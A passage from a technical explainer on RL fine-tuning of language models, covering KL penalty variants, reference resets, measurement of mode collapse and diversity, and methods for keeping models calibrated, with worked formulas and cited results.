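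Training without an anchor can also stay stable for a long time if something else keeps the responses varied. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without a KL penalty, using a mix of 13 prompt templates, each with its own format reward. The model reached its best average over five mathematics benchmarks, 45.2%, at step 2,720, compared with 44.1% for DAPO and 42.6% for GRPO.

Other long training runs have also needed an anchor to the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a KL penalty slowed the loss of entropy more reliably than DAPO's changes or a higher sampling temperature. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), Ma, Pu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and on programming. Without a constraint, reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly as KL from the reference surged. The programming reward came from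 compiling the code and running tests, so a reliable checker does not by itself prevent this drop.

The argument for dropping the penalty is based on accuracy in the trained task. Li and colleagues measured losses on factual and unanswerable questions, and a mathematics benchmark would not detect those losses. A developer whose model will only solve problems that a program can check may reasonably accept them. They matter much more for a general assistant, because users often can't check its answers.

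### Weaker penalties on uncertain tokens

A penalty can also vary from token to token. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weighted it by how certain the reference is:

penalty on a token = c^k log(model / ref)

c = (H_max − H) / H_max

Here H is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, H_max is its largest possible value, and k sets how quickly the penalty weakens as the reference becomes less certain. In the three-city example, c is 0.18, so with k = 1 the penalty is about a fifth of its usual size. Where the reference is almost certain, c is close to 1 and the penalty stays near its usual size.

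They tested this on an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model first learned to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then practised on eight-digit numbers with a reward for correct answers. Its errors clustered at a few "critical tokens", where it tended to treat the longer number as if it had fewer digits. Under an ordinary penalty, its probability of choosing correctly at these tokens often fell back to the starting level. Under the weighted penalty, that probability rose and stayed high, and accuracy was significantly better.

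The experiment is small, and the weighting doesn't help where the reference is confidently wrong. It may also protect calibration poorly, because the weighted penalty is weakest at uncertain tokens. Those tokens often decide the final answer, so they largely determine how confident the model is when an evaluator samples it repeatedly. Vassoyan and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so this remains untested.

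### References that move

A fixed reference can hinder long training runs, because the penalty grows as the model improves. *Scaling Up RL* periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarts the optimiser. Huang and colleagues found that on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, resetting the reference every 80 to 160 steps led to higher accuracy than never changing it. On Qwen3-8B-Base, resetting it at every step gave fast early gains but later instability, which they stopped by freezing the reference after 110 or 180 steps.

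Resets remove the limit on how far the model can move in total. With no entropy term, the optimum of each round multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is now the reward. After n rounds that reach their optimum, the result is proportional to

ref(y) exp(n r(y)/β)

This is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of β/n. Suppose "Sydney" has a reward of 1, the other cities have a reward of 0, and β = 1. The probability of "Sydney" rises from 0.30 to 0.54, 0.76 and 0.90 over three rounds. After the third round, reverse KL from the latest reference is 0.06 nats, but from the original it is 0.78. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep measuring KL and ECE against the original model, since the penalty in the training log measures only divergence from the latest reference.

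Two training methods with the same optimum can still give different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with keeping it fixed and lowering the penalty to β/n in round n. The falling penalty did better than a constant one but worse than resets. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the model near responses that the reward model scored reliably in the previous round, which a weaker penalty with the original reference doesn't do.

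In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for resetting the anchor. They measure coverage by the average number of samples a model needs to produce a best response. They construct a case in which the base model needs at most six, but policy-gradient training makes the best response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. A fixed anchor doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect final model is too weak to stop the early loss of coverage. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty, and the rounds together can still reach the optimum.

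The construction requires rewards with more than two levels. With one question and a reward of 1 or 0, the average reward is the probability of a right answer, so it can't rise while that probability falls. The theorem therefore applies more directly to reward models than to simple checkers, although training a real network on one question can still make right answers to another less likely.

Ma and colleagues set a different target for each response. The frozen reference model rewrites the trained model's response with as few changes as possible, and the trained model learns from the rewrite if the rewrite earns a higher reward. The reference model leaves a good response unchanged, which puts almost no constraint on the trained model. Reward kept rising with this method but levelled off with an ordinary KL penalty. On four programming benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct scored 31% higher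 in relative terms with this method than with DAPO. However, the method targets incoherent text, and a fluent response can still be overconfident.

### Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties

A more direct way to protect variety is to change the divergence, either to forward KL or to Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise that compares both models with their average:

JS = ½ KL(model || average) + ½ KL(ref || average)

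It is symmetric and can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The table compares four penalties when the three-city model changes in different ways. In the last three columns, "Canberra" and "Sydney" share the remaining probability two to one.

| Penalty (nats) | Sharpened to T = 0.5 | "Melbourne" cut to 0.001 | "Melbourne" cut to 0 | "Melbourne" raised to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 1.76 |
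| Forward KL | 0.121 | 0.37 | infinite | 1.76 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.37 |
| Skewed reverse KL, α = 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.08 |

Only forward KL imposes a very large penalty for dropping an answer. The skewed penalty for removing "Melbourne" altogether is only 0.020 nats. Li, Cao and colleagues describe the skewed penalty as strict about lowering probabilities because C(u) falls without limit as u approaches zero. But the effect of C(u) on a token's score also scales with the token's probability, so it vanishes as that probability approaches zero.

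The skewed penalty has a different shape from ordinary reverse KL. Under reverse KL, the penalty for raising "Melbourne" to 0.9 is 17 times the penalty for removing it, compared with 4 times under the skewed version. Even if a developer increased β to compensate for the skewed penalty's weakness, it would still penalize new answers less relative to removed ones.

Forward KL can also leave room for answers that are new to the reference. If a model starts out identical to the reference, then moves 10% of its probability to an answer with zero probability under the reference and scales down the rest proportionally, forward KL is only 0.105 nats while reverse KL is infinite. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) uses forward KL for this reason, arguing that reverse KL stops the model from finding solutions outside the reference's range.

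Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use forward KL as a form of rehearsal. Before training, they sample the reference's answers and separate the questions it almost always gets right from the rest. The model then trains on the harder questions with no anchor, and on the easier ones with a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty computed from the stored answers, so the reference doesn't have to run during training.

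Both versions improved Pass@1 and Pass@k over GRPO in tests on mathematics and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. But there is little reason to expect the method to improve calibration on hard questions, because it doesn't anchor the model to the reference there. On easy questions it stores only correct answers, so it reinforces the reference's correct answers but not its uncertainty.

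The effect of these penalties also depends on how they are estimated. *DyJR* (2026), which anchors the model to its own recent successes, points out that the log 2 limit applies to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between full distributions, and that single-sample estimates can be much larger. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) shows that a forward KL term calculated from the trained model's own samples pushes up the probability of every sampled token, so it barely restrains the model. Using samples from the reference model avoids this problem.

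### Choosing β from a sweep

Published values of β range from 0.001 to 0.1 and above, and none suits every set-up. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that the penalty preserves less variety as β approaches zero. If the program sums the penalty over the whole response, a reward of 1 offsets a log ratio of 1,000 nats at β = 0.001, compared with 25 at β = 0.04.

A developer can start with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.1, keeping the reference, estimator, training steps and prompts the same. If the loss also includes an entropy term, λ should change in proportion to β. Each run needs four kinds of measurement:

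- single-answer accuracy and Pass@k on the trained task
- accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC on the trained task and on factual questions outside it
- reverse KL, the average of log(model/ref) over complete responses from the trained model
- forward KL, the average of log(ref/model) over complete responses from the reference

The developer can generate the reference's responses once and score them with every trained model. A few responses to which a trained model assigns almost no probability can dominate the forward KL, so the median is worth recording too.

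If both KLs are low and accuracy has barely improved, β is probably too large. If reverse KL is low but forward KL is high, the model has dropped answers that the reference would give, and the ARMOR results suggest that raising β is an inefficient way to recover them. Adding the reference's answers to the training data or switching to a forward KL penalty targets the missing answers directly. If both KLs are low but ECE is high, the reference is probably miscalibrated, and raising β won't help. Average confidence shows whether a rise in ECE comes from higher confidence or lower accuracy.

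It helps to decide before the sweep how much extra calibration error is acceptable, then choose the most accurate run within that limit and repeat it with another random seed. For GRPO on the 3B model in CARE-RFT, β = 0.04 would fall within a limit of 0.03 above the base model's ECE, but β = 0 would exceed it. The best setting may lie between these two values, where reverse KL might keep more of the gain in mathematics at nearly the same ECE.

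## Checking for mode collapse

Mode collapse is a loss of distinct kinds of answer, so that repeated samples have nearly the same content. It often comes with a fall in token entropy, but each can happen without the other, so a developer has to check for mode collapse separately.

Suppose a model solves a problem in one of three equally likely ways, and each solution is 1,000 tokens long. If one token decides the method and the model gives every other token probability 1, average token entropy is log 3 divided by 1,000, or about 0.001 nats. This would look like entropy collapse in a training log, although the model still uses all three methods.

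A model that always tells the same story can still have high token entropy if its wording varies. If it picks each word uniformly from four synonyms, for example, its token entropy is log 4, or 1.39 nats. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found a milder version of this in instruction-tuned models, whose stories and other open-ended responses stayed similar in meaning even at a high sampling temperature. They attribute much of the effect to chat templates, the markers that structure a conversation.

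### Counting distinct right answers

Counting distinct answers is easiest when a program can tell them apart. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced ModeBench, a benchmark of tasks with several right answers, such as colouring a graph or choosing ingredients for a snack. Its checker determines whether a response is right and, if so, which right answer it gives.

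Let P be the probability that one sample is right, and let q_c be the share of right samples that give answer c. Then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

distinct@k = Σ [1 − (1 − P q_c)^k]

pairwise diversity = 1 − Σ q_c²

Distinct@k is the expected number of different correct answers among k samples. Pairwise diversity is the probability that two correct samples give different answers. The table shows a question with four correct answers. Before training they are equally likely, and afterwards one makes up 85% of the correct samples.

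| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Pass@8 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Distinct@8 | 0.73 | 1.92 |
| Pairwise diversity | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Effective number of answers, 1 / Σ q_c² | 4 | 1.37 |

Distinct@8 rises because the model is correct more often, which hides the loss of variety. Pairwise diversity doesn't depend on P, so it shows the loss. An evaluator can estimate it as the share of pairs of correct samples that differ. The estimate needs at least two correct samples per question, so a comparison should use only questions that have them both before and after training.

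Stories and jokes have no such checker. An evaluator can use an embedding model, which converts texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, and average the distance between pairs of responses, or have a second language model group the responses by meaning, as for semantic entropy. The result depends on what counts as different, even when a program does the grouping. When d'Aliberti and colleagues counted the two members of a factor pair (such as 3 and 8 for 24) as one answer in a ModeBench task, one training method's advantage fell from 0.43 distinct answers per question to 0.08.

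### Pass@k and forward KL

When a benchmark checks only final answers, Pass@k at a large k is the usual substitute. It falls if training removes the only route by which the model sometimes solved a hard problem. From N samples of which c are right, the standard estimate is

Pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 right answers among 64 samples, Pass@8 is 0.42.

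In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues write that RLVR often raises Pass@1 while lowering Pass@k. The ModeBench researchers also tested models on ordinary mathematics benchmarks after training them with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Pass@32 fell from 87.5% to 76.7% on AMC 2023 and from 62.8% to 54.6% on OlympiadBench, but changed much less on four other tests.

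Pass@k is of little use for multiple-choice questions, because guessing among four options succeeds at least once in 32 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. It also can't detect when a model has lost alternative solutions to a problem it still solves.

Forward KL can detect that loss, and in the ARMOR experiments it was high even where reverse KL was low. But it also rises when a model stops giving wrong answers, which is the purpose of training. To separate the two effects, a developer can keep only the reference's right answers to a question and calculate

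forward KL on right answers = average of log(ref / model) + log(P_model / P_ref)

where P_model and P_ref are the two models' accuracies on that question. This follows from applying the definition of forward KL to the right answers alone. In the table's example it is 0.90 nats. A model that reached the same accuracy with four equally likely answers would score zero. The developer should group the responses by answer first, so that changes of wording don't count.

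### How much variety models lose

On ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of task with three algorithms: GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, which gives right answers more weight when they are rare. Pairwise diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming questions in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. For the smallest model they tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, the number of right answers beyond the first in eight samples fell by 98% to 99%.

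The same researchers tested seven frontier models without training them, and each averaged fewer than 1.5 effective answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, was right in all 1,024 attempts at a set of graph-colouring problems, but 95% of pairs of its answers to the same problem were identical. On the hardest programming questions, which had about 355 known right answers each, 512 samples produced an average of 1.34.

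These tests don't show which stage of training narrowed the range of the frontier models' answers, since the researchers had no earlier versions to compare. The prompt also contributed. When the researchers removed hints about how to solve the algebra problems, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 0.87 more distinct answers per eight correct ones. An evaluator should therefore repeat the check with a neutrally worded prompt.

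Raising the temperature didn't reliably restore variety. After Dr. GRPO training, the smallest model's pairwise diversity stayed at or below 0.021 at all six temperatures tested, up to 2. With explicit reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol's number of distinct correct answers in eight samples rose from 0.67 at temperature 0 to 1.15 at temperature 2, while its accuracy fell from 62% to 56%. Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 97% at temperature 1 to 21% at 1.5, largely because most of its responses hit the length limit.

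### A correctness reward has no favourite answer

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* attributes mode collapse to the reward. It claims in Proposition 4.1 that every optimal model settles on a single correct response. The proof relies on average reward being a linear function of the response probabilities. A linear function over all possible distributions reaches its maximum at a corner, where one response has all the probability.

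The argument shows that some optimum lies at a corner, but not that every optimum does. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, and d'Aliberti and colleagues both point out that every mixture of two right responses scores 1, because the average reward is the sum of their probabilities. The reward neither favours nor discourages collapse, so collapse must have another cause.

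One cause is the way training reinforces what it samples. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rate at which the ratio between two answers changes under very small updates:

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i A_i − p_j A_j

Here p is an answer's probability and A is its advantage. Two right answers have the same advantage, so the more probable one pulls ahead, as "Canberra" did over "It's Canberra" in the earlier example.

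Suppose the two right wordings start at 0.5 and 0.1, and one wrong answer has the remaining 0.4. The score z of each right wording rises at a rate proportional to exp(z), with the same constant for both, so exp(−z) falls equally fast for both. The difference between the two values of exp(−z) therefore stays at its starting level of 1/0.1 − 1/0.5, or 8. As the leading wording's score rises without limit, its exp(−z) approaches zero and the other's approaches 8, so the trailing score levels off.

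| Accuracy | 60% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the two right wordings | 5 | 10.6 | 33 | 102 |
| Rarer wording's share of right answers | 16.7% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

In the same idealised setting, d'Aliberti and colleagues proved that Dr. GRPO and MaxRL follow the same average path at different speeds, so the table applies to both.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the ratio grows exponentially, but this holds only if the advantages stay constant. With a reward of 1 or 0, the advantage of a right answer is 1 − P, which shrinks as the model improves. The example still ends in complete collapse, but slowly, and the rarer wording has half its original share when accuracy reaches 90%. The small ModeBench model lost far more than that. Sampling noise probably explains some of the difference. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16, so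 training can rarely reinforce it. Shared weights, which the calculation ignores, may also contribute.

### What the KL penalty preserves

Juneja and colleagues proved that a reverse KL penalty leaves every option with some probability and concluded that it prevents collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, as their title states: *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Both rely on the same formula for the optimum, in which the ratio between any two answers is

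π*(a) / π*(b) = [ref(a) / ref(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

The table shows how much the last factor multiplies the reference's odds.

| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | e^25, about 72 billion | e^1000 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 12 | e^100 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 0.04, if the reference model gave two answers equal probability and one earned a reward of 1 and the other 0, the second would appear about once in 72 billion samples. GX-Chen and colleagues are therefore right that, in practice, a slightly better answer can take nearly all the probability when rewards are graded, such as a reward model's scores.

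Equally rewarded answers, by contrast, keep their ratio at every β, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" stay at 5 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse too, because a smaller β never makes an answer that the reference rarely gives more likely relative to equally rewarded ones. But it never makes one relatively less likely either, so it is more accurate to say that the penalty preserves whatever narrowness the reference already has. At this optimum, pairwise diversity among right answers is the same as in the reference, so the optimum can't explain the falls on ModeBench.

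Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) addresses mode collapse by changing the reward instead of the penalty. Two answers have the same probability at the optimum when r + β log ref is the same for both. MARA therefore raises the reward of a good but rare answer until it is as probable as a good and common one. If one wording is five times as likely as another under the reference model and β = 0.04, the rarer wording needs a reward 0.064 higher (0.04 × log 5). In tests on language models and on models that generate molecules, MARA increased variety without lowering quality. The reward must capture everything the user cares about, because MARA promotes any rare answer that scores well.

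Switching to a forward KL penalty doesn't rescue rare right answers, as GX-Chen and colleagues also warn. Maximising the average reward minus β KL(ref || model) gives

π*(y) = β ref(y) / (ν − r(y))

where ν is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards again preserve the reference's ratio. The difference is in the wrong answers. If the reference is right 30% of the time and β = 0.04, they keep a total probability of about 0.03, compared with almost nothing under reverse KL. Forward KL's protection against dropped answers therefore costs some accuracy, and it doesn't even out the answers that remain.

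### A small β and an unreachable ideal

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the KL penalty in GRPO limits drift from the reference but still lets the model settle on one high-reward answer. The formula for the optimum rules this out when rewards are equal, so training must have failed to reach the optimum. Dymetman offers an explanation of this kind for rewards of 1 and 0.

As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. Of all the distributions that are always right, it is the closest to the reference in reverse KL. If the reference is right with probability P_ref, the β that gives an accuracy of μ at the optimum is

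β = 1 / [log(μ / (1 − μ)) + log((1 − P_ref) / P_ref)]

An accuracy of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Developers typically choose much smaller values. With β = 0.1 and a reference that is right 10% of the time, the optimal model is right 99.96% of the time, so the training target is effectively the filtered model.

A real network may be unable to represent that model. To do so, it would have to adjust its probabilities at every token according to which continuations will turn out right. Concentrating on one memorised answer is much easier. The objective compares two models by

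difference in accuracy − β × difference in reverse KL

At β = 0.04, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets 0.25 nats of additional distance from the reference model. At β = 0.001, it offsets 10 nats. If the network can't be both accurate and varied, training with a small β favors accuracy over variety.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model predicts the last token from the middle one alone, so it can't represent the filtered model.

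| β | Entropy of the sequence (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At β = 0.2 the trained model averages only 0.37 nats per token but still gives three right answers, so low token entropy again doesn't mean the model gives a single answer.

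The model's limits explain only part of this collapse. A model of this type can give three different answers and always be right, by choosing the first token at random and copying it twice. Mixing 000, 111 and 222 in the reference's proportions is as accurate as always writing 000 and stays closer to the reference, so it scores higher at every β. The training path therefore caused the fall from three answers to one. Dymetman reports that collapse also occurred with a model that could represent the filtered model exactly, because the steep early gains in accuracy led it toward a single answer. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. This suggests lowering β in stages, though the evidence comes from a toy model.

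Another option is to train directly toward the filtered model with forward KL, which is finite even though the filtered model gives wrong answers no probability. In the toy example, the model that minimised this divergence gave varied answers but was right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference. More expressive networks should face a milder trade-off between variety and accuracy. Drawing on research on forgetting, Lambert cautions that forward KL makes a model spread its probability to cover the new target and can take probability away from older knowledge.

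### Reinforcing rare answers

Sinha and colleagues remove the advantage of common answers by dividing each reward by the answer's current probability. The score of answer i then changes at the rate

r_i − p_i (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K)

where K is the number of possible answers. The scores stop changing when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, so all the right answers become equally likely.

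In practice, their method, IPS-GRPO, estimates each answer's probability from the sampled group. Suppose six of eight samples give one right answer, one gives another right answer and one is wrong. The scaled rewards are 1/0.75, or 1.33, for the common right answer, 8 for the rare one and 0 for the wrong one. The average reward is 2, so the common answer has a negative advantage even though it is right, and training shifts probability toward the rare one.

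On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO settled on one region despite an entropy bonus, while IPS-GRPO covered all four. IPS-GRPO's distance from the ideal distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. In four dimensions the gap was smaller, with distances of 0.00037 for IPS-GRPO and 0.00052 for GRPO.

Sinha and colleagues respond to the case for KL regularisation by arguing that the penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse, so its strength needs careful tuning. With their scaling, β just sets a compromise between matching the reference model and giving answers probability in proportion to their reward. Their criticism has merit, because the penalty pulls less on an answer as the answer becomes rarer. But they overstate it when they say that collapse is inevitable with or without a KL term. At the optimum, the penalty balances the pressure toward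 collapse, and the answers' probabilities have the same ratio as in the reference model.

Another drawback of making probability proportional to reward is that wrong answers with partial credit can together get most of the probability. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the best answer gets only about 9%.

IPS-GRPO can't reinforce an answer that is missing from the current group. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this limit by storing one example of each distinct right answer the model finds and training on all the stored examples equally. Adding this method to Dr. GRPO on the smallest model raised average pairwise diversity from 0.004 to 0.372 and also raised Pass@8. Storing only the first right answer to each question was enough to raise diversity to 0.218.

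They also compared this replay with reverse KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.3. In the snack task, the reference already had a pairwise diversity of 0.91. A penalty of β = 0.3 kept diversity at 0.93 with a Pass@8 of 83%, while replay reached 0.56 and 80%. In algebra, the reference was less varied, and the same penalty held Pass@8 to 21%, compared with 82% for replay. Diversity was low with both methods, at 0.10 for the penalty and 0.04 for replay. A KL penalty is therefore a good way to protect variety when the reference is already varied and accurate, but it can block learning when the reference is weak.

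### Typicality bias in human ratings

Preference training adds a cause of collapse that a right-or-wrong checker doesn't have. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people rate familiar-sounding text more highly than equally good but unusual text. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

r(y) = true quality + α log ref(y)

where ref is the base model, whose log probability measures how typical a text is, and α is the strength of the bias. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The two responses in each pair had the same rating for correctness, so the researchers could ask whether the more typical one was rated more helpful. It tended to be, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

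A typical response may be clearer or better organised than an equally correct but less typical one, so part of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference.

With this reward and a reverse KL penalty, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(true quality / β)

When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the typicality term determines which become more likely. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the base model, and α = 0.57. The first joke's probability rises to 0.72 at β = 1 and to 0.99 at β = 0.1. These figures only illustrate the formula, because the researchers estimated α from log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole response.

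Biased ratings change the optimum, so even a perfectly trained model would lose the reference's variety, and a smaller β would make it lose more. It would keep that variety if it were trained with a checker that scores all right answers equally.

Prompting can still recover much of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, instead of one response several times. In creative writing, this raised diversity to 1.6–2.1 times the level from direct prompts and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked directly to name US states, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out were within a KL divergence of 0.12 of the states' frequencies in a pretraining dataset.

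The benefit may come mostly from asking for a list, not from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% for the plain request and 87.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A list prompt is also a useful diagnostic. If a model repeats itself across separate samples but gives varied answers in a list, changing the prompt may be enough to fix the repetition.

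### When a narrower output is better

Whether lost variety matters depends on the use. Someone who asks for a capital city, a dosage or a file in a fixed format wants the same right answer every time, and different wordings add nothing. d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that an unusual answer may be riskier or more costly even if it passes a checker. In these cases a developer can accept low diversity, as long as accuracy holds up.

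Variety is worth keeping when someone will choose among the samples, as in brainstorming, or when a program will search them for one that works. It also helps when circumstances change. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four correct answers from each model and then withdrew an option, such as a colour or an ingredient. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the chance that at least one answer still worked by 20 percentage points in graph colouring and 10 in the snack task. In algebra, where replay had added almost no variety, the chance rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

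A model that simulates a population should give each answer as often as the population would. If 60% of people would choose one option and 40% another, a model that always gives the majority's choice is wrong about the population, and so is one that splits its answers evenly. A higher diversity score therefore isn't always an improvement, and the right test is how far the model's answers diverge from the real proportions.

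For factual questions, a developer should measure the diversity of final answers, not of their wording, and compare it with accuracy, because a narrow set of answers is justified only where the model is usually right. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model can always word the answer "Canberra" the same way without harm. But if the model is unsure between Canberra and Sydney and training makes it always say Sydney, it will look completely confident in a wrong answer when sampled repeatedly.

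## Restoring calibration without losing accuracy

A reverse KL penalty, as in CARE-RFT, prevents some of the calibration error that reward training causes. Developers can also prepare the model during supervised fine-tuning, add a calibration term to the reward, or correct the model after training. In most published tests, these methods lower calibration error with little loss of accuracy. Some change token probabilities, while others teach the model to write an accurate confidence estimate after its answer and can leave its token distribution as sharp as before.

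Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, gives the same answer to a question every time, and writes "confidence 0.6" after each answer. Its stated confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence measured from repeated samples is 1, with an ECE of 0.40. A person can use the written number to decide how far to trust the answer, but it doesn't help a program that samples the model repeatedly to find alternative answers.

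### Label smoothing

Supervised fine-tuning treats the next token of each training response as the only right one, so a model that memorises its training data gives that token a probability close to 1. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the target probability and spreads it equally over the whole vocabulary of K tokens:

loss = −(1 − ε) log p(right token) − (ε / K) Σ log p(v)

where the sum covers every token v. With three tokens and ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the right token has a probability of 0.933 and the others have 0.033 each. Apart from a constant, the second term is ε times KL(uniform || model), the opposite direction from the confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues.

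Smoothing flattens the model's predictions whether or not they were too confident. If the training data contains three tokens in the proportions 6 to 3 to 1, a smoothed model that fits it perfectly gives the first token a probability of 0.573 instead of 0.6, so it is slightly underconfident. The method therefore improves calibration only where fine-tuning would otherwise cause overconfidence.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning often worsens calibration. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, instruction-tuned versions of open models were visibly more overconfident than their base models. When they fine-tuned base models on a Tülu 3 dataset, label smoothing reduced calibration error with a negligible effect on accuracy.

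This need not contradict the earlier result that supervised fine-tuning left Mistral-7B better calibrated than preference training did. Log loss favours calibration only on data like the training data, and general instructions contain little information about how often a model is right on MMLU.

The benefit of smoothing was clear for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but much smaller for the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct. Smoothing also needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and many memory-saving implementations of log loss don't support this. The researchers wrote their own GPU code to limit the extra memory needed.

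### Fine-tuning that preserves entropy

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GEM, a replacement for log loss in supervised fine-tuning. GEM aims to preserve variety because later training stages need varied samples to learn from.

Log loss raises the score of the training token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. GEM lowers the others in proportion to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, so unlikely tokens lose less. Suppose a model gives "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the training token is "Sydney". With a learning rate of 1, log loss changes the three scores by −0.60, +0.70 and −0.10. At the setting used in the experiments, GEM changes them by −0.69, +0.74 and −0.05.

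Li and colleagues prove that GEM's optimum is the one that minimises

KL(model || data) − γ H(model)

This is the earlier objective with the data as the reference, a KL weight of 1 and λ = −γ. The experiments use γ = 0.43, so the optimum is the data distribution at a temperature of 1.43. If the data proportions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model at this optimum would assign probabilities of 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. It would be underconfident in the most likely outcome by 7 percentage points, which could offset some of the later sharpening.

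The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a set of prompts and model-written responses. The entropy of its outputs was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with log loss. On HumanEval, a programming test, the two models did about equally well with a single answer (32.6% and 32.7%), but Pass@100, the share of problems solved by at least one of 100 answers, was 82.5% with GEM and 75.5% with log loss. GEM also caused less forgetting, as average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with log loss. Training with GEM takes nearly the same memory and time as training with log loss.

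These results cover variety and accuracy but not calibration error, and the models were not trained with reinforcement learning afterwards. GEM is a reasonable way to start reward training with more entropy, but it is unknown how much of that entropy would remain after hundreds of RLVR steps.

### A reward for accurate confidence

During reinforcement learning, a developer can ask the model to write its confidence after each answer and include the accuracy of that number in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the stated confidence is q, and R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

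reward = R − (q − R)²

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers, one with a 0.6 chance of being right and the other with a 0.3 chance.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
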